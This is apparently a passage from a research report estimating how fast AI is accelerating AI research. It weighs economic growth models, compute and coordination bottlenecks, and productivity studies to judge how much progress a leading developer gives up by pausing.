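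Some earlier models also divided research into tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two of them, by Davidson and by Epoch AI, which forecast how much additional effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. If that gap is large, the speed-up builds gradually, and what the leading developer loses by pausing grows over a longer period.

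Cunningham and colleagues work out when partial automation is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff. In a simplified version, let s be the number of times research effort doubles when software efficiency doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, s is 1. If people still do some of the work, s is smaller, because better software speeds up only the automated part. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>sλ−β</sup>, and progress accelerates only if s times r is above 1. This requires s to exceed about 0.83 if r is 1.2, or about 0.53 if r is 1.9.

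To compare this condition with data, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising lately, and they don't rule out that it could reach 15% soon.

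A company below the threshold can still lose more by pausing as time goes on, because the condition assumes a fixed number of chips and staff, and companies keep adding both.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose two steps each use half the computing power of a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing power for that step to almost nothing, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient. A leader that used measurements from such a spurt to estimate the cost of a pause after it ended would overestimate that cost.

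### What forecasters expected in 2025

Because the models are so uncertain, one alternative is to ask people for probabilities. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general. Of the experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a field relevant to AI, and three more had done machine learning research.

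The survey's main question was how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median answer was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, and expected any rapid gains to come from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run.

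METR also asked how the answers would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, reaching 20.5%. Better results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

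With 18 participants, one or two people changing their minds could shift a median noticeably, and on several questions the answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. METR calls the results suggestive, but they show that in mid-2025 even people who followed AI closely thought a threefold acceleration within three and a half years was unlikely.

Since then AI has taken on far more of the research, and capabilities have improved faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well different curves predicted results on four measures, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. It attributes this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This training is the kind of post-training advance that both groups had considered most likely to bring rapid gains. The acceleration is weaker evidence of a feedback loop,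 because a new training method can speed up progress whether people or AI systems discover it.

The survey's question is still open, but little time remains because the last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If progress ran at its 2018–2024 pace until then, the period's final six months would need four and a half years' worth of progress, nine times that pace. A smaller speed-up would be enough if it started sooner.

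## What could limit the speed-up

In the growth equation, research effort R is a single quantity, so adding AI researchers always speeds up progress. But a real company also needs chips for its experiments, time to train each model, ways to divide up the work, and people for the tasks AI does badly. If any of these slows the leading developer, it also limits how much progress the developer gives up by pausing.

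### Experiment compute

A million AI researchers could choose and design experiments better than a thousand people, but they would still have the same chips to run those experiments on. How much this limits the speed-up depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with production functions, which are formulas that relate inputs to output.

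Let K be experiment compute, and let L be research labour by people and AI together. The Cobb-Douglas function is

R = K<sup>γ</sup> · L<sup>1−γ</sup>

where γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights, γ is 1/2. Ten times as much labour on the same chips then multiplies research output by the square root of ten, or 3.16. Another tenfold increase multiplies it by 3.16 again, and there is no upper limit.

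The constant-elasticity function allows for a limit:

R = [γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1−γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, if one input is fixed, it limits output however much of the other is added. For example, if σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with equal weights and K fixed at 1, ten units of labour give 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. Adding more labour only shrinks the 0.05 towards zero, so output can never exceed 2.

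| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.16 | 31.6 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.77 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 2.31 | 3.76 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the highest figure for the speed-up is less than twice the lowest, but with a thousand times the labour it is about 16 times the lowest. Two people could therefore agree about how much AI speeds up research today and still disagree sharply about an intelligence explosion.

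Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what companies buy. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will buy much more compute per employee. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, high enough that there would be no ceiling on the speed-up.

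A second estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models keep growing, so an experiment close to frontier size needs more compute every year. The number of experiments a company can run therefore depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of one experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments, fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

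The same spending records thus support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as the input, and the data are too poor to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although with equal weights the ceiling would still be more than 300 times the starting pace.

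Limited compute can prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at frontier companies goes to compute, and they use that share as γ. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the AI labour would then raise research output by only 26%. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 3, and all their estimates of r are lower.

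Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Labour and the number of experiments then grow together, which brings the threshold for r back down to 1.

Over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed down. If only near-frontier experiments count, as a sceptic could argue, then perhaps the growing number of researchers made up for having fewer of them, which would mean that labour can replace experiments to some extent.

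Forethought also distrusts values of σ borrowed from other industries, which imply that AI progress could never exceed between 2 and 100 times its present pace. Economists typically estimated these values from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. This relies heavily on the judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible.

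AI could also learn more from each experiment by choosing better experiments, a skill researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems' taste with that of human experts. It estimates that the benefit, expressed as an equivalent increase in compute, doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project had assumed about eight points in its takeoff model. Using the new figure raises the share of simulations in which better taste is enough to keep progress accelerating from 51% to 88%. This result depends on assumptions about aspects of taste that the test doesn't measure, and it assumes that the recent rate of improvement will continue.

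Small experiments are less useful if a method works only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats such methods as a possible compute bottleneck, but calls the evidence shaky. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that these methods count against an explosion but guesses that the effect is small. Measurements of progress taken years apart would combine gains from better methods with gains from scale, but Davidson thinks companies measure every few months.

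### Work that many agents cannot share

The exponent λ in the growth equation accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, but the equation sets no limit on the speed-up. If chips were plentiful and λ were 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI's head of economics argues that this can't be right (Trammell, 2026).

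The argument starts from the observation that two research teams writing the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. A factory owner who doubles every input, by comparison, can at least make twice as many of the same goods. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or AI systems do them at the same time, and combine the results.

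Trammell imagines a robot factory trying to become more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example from AI. In Trammell's model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the technology for using it in parallel. Trammell thinks raw effort has usually been scarcer, but automation could make the technology the scarcer one.

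Progress after automation then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of research effort, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out when inputs are fixed.

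Within AI research, Trammell identifies two obstacles. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips can run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Second, researchers must learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. They can't try everything at once, because even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible models.

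*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds on two older rules that quantify these obstacles. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast as one worker could. Under Brooks's law, the communication burden grows with the square of the team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, while a thousand agents form almost 500,000.

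AI agents have advantages over people in working together, because a new copy starts with everything the others know, and agents can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, which would raise the limit but not remove it. Copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train more varied agents, and each agent could develop better judgment about which ideas to pursue.

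Nobody has good evidence on how many AI agents can work on the same problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the limit rises as those tools improve.

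### The time a training run takes

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines one sequential step, retraining. Training a leading model takes about three months, so acceleration might seem impossible if every improvement in the AI researchers had to wait for a new training run.

Forethought roughly estimates that, leaving out training time, software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole process, the company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling in efficiency to train an equally capable model on half the compute. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. If a single doubling would otherwise have been enough, the company needs two, so retraining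 matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

Forethought's spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. The model starts when AI takes over all the research. By then, software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but a training run still takes 100 days. In one typical case, the explosion takes 16 months with retraining and five months without it. An explosion lasting less than ten months requires very extreme assumptions. If the first run takes 30 days instead of 100, the typical case with retraining takes ten months.

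The two results differ because the simpler calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, while in the spreadsheet automation arrives before they have done this. Retraining would therefore be a bigger obstacle if full automation arrived suddenly than if it arrived gradually.

Both calculations assume that a company can finish training sooner by spreading it over more chips. Trammell's point about serial depth applies to that assumption. On the other hand, neither calculation includes improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompting or cheaper inference.

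### Tasks AI still does badly

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that all depend on one another. (The growth equation comes from a different economist, Charles Jones.) If AI gets 1% better at the tasks it already does, research speeds up by 1% times AI's share of research spending, so a 30% share gives a 0.3% speed-up. That share also falls as AI improves, because more of the budget goes to the people doing the other tasks.

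If an AI does half the tasks perfectly at no cost, and tasks substitute for each other as poorly as in the σ = 0.5 example, research on the same budget goes four times as fast as it would with people doing everything. A more intelligent AI would speed up research further only if it could also do some of the remaining tasks.

The tasks that remain are likely to be what Toner and colleagues call "messy", meaning that they have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or on other people, and are hard to measure success in. Tests of AI seldom include such tasks because clean ones are easier to write and grade, so test scores may overstate how much research AI can do.

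The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research doesn't depend much on the abilities AI lacks. AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but it has shown little sign that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Mathematicians value those abilities for their own sake, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter. AI can find that out by trying huge numbers of methods and measuring the results.

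In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a target that an AI can't game. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Much of the progress in training data has come from better filtering and synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can develop without expertise in other fields. These methods may get harder to use. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought expects a slowdown, though not a halt, once AI surpasses the human experts whose work it learns from.

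### Why the evidence does not settle it

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the sceptical case in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded in November with Daniel Kokotajlo. An intelligence explosion would require AI to use a fixed pool of chips and data so much better that progress speeds up through many orders of magnitude, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support much confidence in this, and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, but doesn't claim to know which limit would stop it.

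Patel summarises Erdil's view as about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Both think the risk is high enough to need a serious plan, but Erdil believes it is too early to pause. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, now forecasts much earlier dates than before. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected human-level AI to take another three decades, but now gives 2040 as the median date for full automation.

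Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and says that better data are needed. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, about 9% per point on the capabilities index against the 15% needed.

More data may not settle the disagreement between sceptics and people who expect fast progress. As Toner and colleagues explain, each side has assumptions that let it treat unwelcome evidence as temporary. As AI takes over more tasks, someone who expects fast progress concludes that the rest will follow sooner. A sceptic can reply that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so with rapid progress it will only reach the hard ones sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottlenecks at Anthropic,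 which could mean that there are none or that they have yet to take effect.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how companies spend their money. If a company gave most of its experiment compute to experiments designed by AI, that would show it trusted the AI's judgement. They also rank research tasks by level, starting with engineering, then running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no tests for the top two levels. *TasteVal* now covers part of that gap.

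### What the limits do to the cost of a paused month

If the speed of research has a ceiling, so does the progress a leader can lose by pausing for a month. In the example with σ at 0.5, the leader never loses more than two months of progress at the old rate, however many AI researchers it has. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, a leader with ten times the labour loses 3.16 months of progress at the old rate, and the loss keeps growing with labour. Neither figure accounts for duplicated work or the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Where there is a ceiling, it rises in proportion to compute, so even a company short of compute would lose more by pausing later if it kept buying chips.

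Limits on how much work can be done in parallel also cap the progress the leading developer loses in a pause, though the cap rises as coordination tools improve. The need to retrain models mostly delays the increase in this loss. In Forethought's central estimate, retraining means that the progress lost in a month-long pause doubles after six software doublings instead of five. If people still do essential tasks, most of the increase comes when AI learns to do the last of them.

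As in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leading company can make up part of the loss if it keeps expanding its research capacity during the pause. Suppose the speed of research is the company's research capacity multiplied by some function of how capable its AI is. A one-month pause leaves the company behind by a month of work at the capacity it had then. Once capacity has doubled, the company can do that work in half a month. Feedback from better AI doesn't change this, because the company passes through the same levels of capability as it would have without the pause.

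Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give an idea of the size of this effect. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, research capacity grew about 3.2-fold a year, or 10% a month. If that growth continued through a one-month pause, OpenAI would be about 0.3 months behind its original schedule a year after restarting, or about half a month behind with λ at 0.6.

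How much of the lost time the leader recovers depends on what limits its progress. If experiment compute is the only constraint, the chips that arrive during the pause cut the delay to about a quarter of a month after a year. If the constraint is a sequence of steps that more chips can't shorten, the full month's delay remains. Recovery also takes time. At OpenAI's growth rates, and with no duplicated work, the company would still be about three-quarters of a month behind three months after restarting, so a leader that paused in the middle of a fast explosion would recover little before the most important advances arrived.

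## How much faster AI makes researchers

Most published evidence that AI speeds up AI research is about how fast individual people work, how much code they write and which tasks they can leave to agents. The researcher speed-up is the factor by which AI increases how much a researcher gets done in a given time. For Anthropic alone, 2026 figures cited as evidence of this speed-up range from about 1.5 to 8, mostly because they measure different things.

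### METR's 2025 trial and its follow-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports on a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, about two hours long on average, from large open-source projects they had worked on for around five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

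Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they estimated the saving at 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code, commits or pull requests (proposed code changes) and found gains of 14% to 51%, but those counts can go up without more work getting done.

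The trial tested programmers who knew their code unusually well, on projects with strict standards, using models that are now long out of date. Its slowdown is therefore not a reliable estimate of AI's effect today. But the programmers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed were off by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because much of the evidence from 2026 consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

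METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, though both results were compatible with no effect. In February 2026 METR said the data were an unreliable guide to the real effect, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

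Some programmers refused to take part in METR's study. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it. To see how much this matters, suppose a programmer has one task like that and nine that take two hours either way. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed-up of 1.9. If the programmer leaves out the long task, there is no speed-up to measure in the other nine.

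METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the results probably understate the speed-up, but can't say by how much.

### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

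Speed here means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value means how much more the work is worth to the person's team or employer. Speed can rise more than value when AI makes minor jobs quick to do. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on analysis without AI, and the other half using AI to build data dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the dashboards are only as useful as 30 hours of analysis, the week produced the equivalent of 50 hours of analysis instead of 40, and its value rose by a factor of 1.25.

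Value is closer to what determines the pace of AI research, but it is harder to estimate. On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. These answers fit the premise that better models speed up research more, but people who have read a lot about AI progress might give the same answers regardless of how much AI had helped their own work.

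METR gives several reasons to think the survey answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Anthropic's staff reported a higher figure, a fourfold productivity gain, which the company published in April 2026 in the system card (a kind of safety report) for its model Mythos Preview. According to METR, the figure came from a poll of 130 people on Slack.

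Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, argues that the true figure is probably far lower. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the staff survey behind the 4x figure, including what it meant by productivity. The figure could mean that losing AI would be as bad for the company as having everyone work at a quarter of their speed, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. It could also mean that AI is worth three extra colleagues for every employee, which is much less useful because four people can't finish a chain of dependent steps four times as fast as one. Or the staff may only have meant that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, a measure inflated by things like dashboards that they built only because AI made it easy.

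Greenblatt thinks a fourfold gain in the first sense is very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the gain is 1.55-fold, or 1.75-fold for research engineering alone. Greenblatt also thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. This estimate, too, is a judgement without a measurement behind it. But Greenblatt explains what the number means and would change a forecast if it were different. If the fourfold figure were confirmed, Greenblatt's median forecast for fully automated coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3.

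A question OpenAI asked its researchers in the autumn is easier to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. If 40% is the most they would give up, and the alternative is having no agents, then 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, which would be equivalent to multiplying the staff by about 1.7. Adding staff helps less than speeding up existing staff by the same factor, so the speed-up per researcher would be smaller than 1.7, and not far from Greenblatt's guess.

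All of these answers depend on comparing the week a person had with the week they would have had without AI, which nobody can observe. Of these studies, only the 2025 trial checked people's impressions against measured times, and the impressions were wrong even about whether AI had made the work faster or slower.

### What the amount of code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The figure was 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

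Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what this implies about the researcher speed-up. Coding is only part of the job, so Kwa treats research as a combination of code and everything else, using the same production functions that economists use for labour and compute. Let M be the growth in code output and c the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI gives no help with other work, the Cobb-Douglas version gives

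researcher speed-up = M<sup>c</sup>

With c at one half, this is 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.83.

The overall speed-up is similar whether code and other work are hard or easy to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by moving time to the other work that now limits them, and coding falls to 17% of their day. To merge eight times as much code in that time, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast. With the extra hours for other work, their overall speed-up is 2.75. At an elasticity of 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, so coding needs to be only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount of code, and the overall speed-up is 2.91.

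The coding share matters much more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty. The same formula gives a speed-up of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

Kwa also had to assume that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as an earlier one, and gives several reasons it might not be. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, programmers added very roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, the real growth in code would be about 4.4-fold, and the speed-up would be between 1.84 and 2.08.

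Some of the new code may have little value. METR staff have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may also write more code because it has become more fun. But AI probably helps with work other than coding too, and if it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the first estimate would rise from 2.83 to about 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

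The trend in Anthropic's figures may be more informative than the level. By the end of 2025 AI was already writing most of the company's code, so Kwa argues that more verbose code can't explain much of the rise from 2.5 times to eight. The same formula converts those two figures into speed-ups of about 1.6 and 2.8, only six months apart. Some of that rise could still be code of little use, which is more tempting to write when it takes less effort.

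### How long agents run and what they finish

OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. But the figure counts the hours agents run, whether or not they achieve anything. If a researcher starts four agents on the same problem and uses one answer, the total includes the hours of all four.

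Spending on AI is also a weak measure of how much faster researchers work. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Emberson fitted the trend that gives *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* its title. OpenAI cautions that spending also rises when people switch to more expensive models. The number of experiments per researcher in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had far more computing power.

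The success rate on real research tasks is a better measure because it is based on completed work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, EconoTimes reports.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they had learned which tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents were no better, whereas if they had started delegating harder tasks, the figures would understate the agents' improvement. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

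Even an accurate success rate isn't enough to work out how much time AI saves, because the saving also depends on how long researchers spend writing instructions and checking results. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take three hours by hand, spends half an hour per task on instructions and checking, and then does the failed ones by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the ten tasks take about 28 hours instead of 30. At 46% they take about 21, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If instructions and checking take an hour per task, the work takes about 33 hours at 23%, which is longer than without AI, and about 26 hours at 46%.

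This example assumes that failed attempts are worthless, but people often rescue them. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention. A company that reports only unaided successes leaves out both the time saved on tasks that needed intervention and the time people spent supervising them.

Success rates also depend on who sets the standard and which tasks they choose. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. METR (2026) notes that most public benchmarks for AI research either report no human results or give only a human score for 8 or 40 hours of work. It also notes that an agent may do well on a textbook problem without being able to improve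 the highly optimised methods a frontier company already uses.

### Newer experiments

If people won't work without AI, an experiment can still compare one AI with another. In a pilot study from November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

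This is the most direct evidence that better models speed up researchers more, which is the second premise of the argument about pauses. It comes from a single task with an obvious measure of success, the kind of work that suits AI best. It also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

An experiment outside AI research suggests why a gain on one task may not lead to more finished work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists free access to its coding agent, Claude Code. Over six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and many people in the control group also used AI. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with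 35% of the control group, so the trial measured the effect of a fairly small difference in use.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company whose researchers work four times as fast doesn't improve its models four times as fast, because they still share the same chips and part of the progress comes from bigger training runs. Greenblatt's rough conversion, in the Redwood Research essay, gives research labour a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. It assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from more training compute. If AI changes only the speed of researchers, then

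progress multiplier = ⅔ × (researcher speed-up)<sup>0.55</sup> + ⅓

The progress multiplier is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to research. A developer that pauses for one month therefore loses that many months of progress at the earlier rate.

| Researcher speed-up | Basis for the figure | Speed of algorithmic progress (old rate = 1) | Old-rate months lost in a one-month pause |
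|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 | Growth in code, taken at face value | 3.1 | 2.4 |

The figures vary much less in the last column than in the first. Even someone who mistook Anthropic's code figure for a researcher speed-up would conclude that a developer who pauses for a month loses 2.4 months of progress at the old rate, rather than eight. All four figures describe the first half of 2026, and researchers have better models now.

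The conversion is uncertain. Greenblatt considers a weight on labour anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and over that range a fourfold speed-up would mean a loss of 1.3 to 2.1 months.

People also disagree about how large a researcher speed-up would double the pace of progress. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3. Kwa estimates about 3.5, but that is for doubling the pace of algorithmic research alone, without the contribution of larger training runs. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, that would mean a fortyfold speed-up, which under Greenblatt's formula would make progress more than five times as fast. Either Anthropic has a very different model of its own research, or its survey measured something other than a researcher speed-up. Outsiders can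 avoid converting speed-ups into progress only by looking directly at the company's pace of progress, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did.

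## How much faster AI capabilities are improving

Measuring the pace of progress directly requires a scale that covers models released years apart. No single test does this, because early models get almost nothing right on a test hard enough to challenge later ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

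### From test scores to a rate of progress

Indices of this kind borrow a method from educational testing. Epoch AI describes it for an index that it built from mathematics tests and rescaled to be comparable with ECI. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model of ability θ gets the question right with probability

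1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

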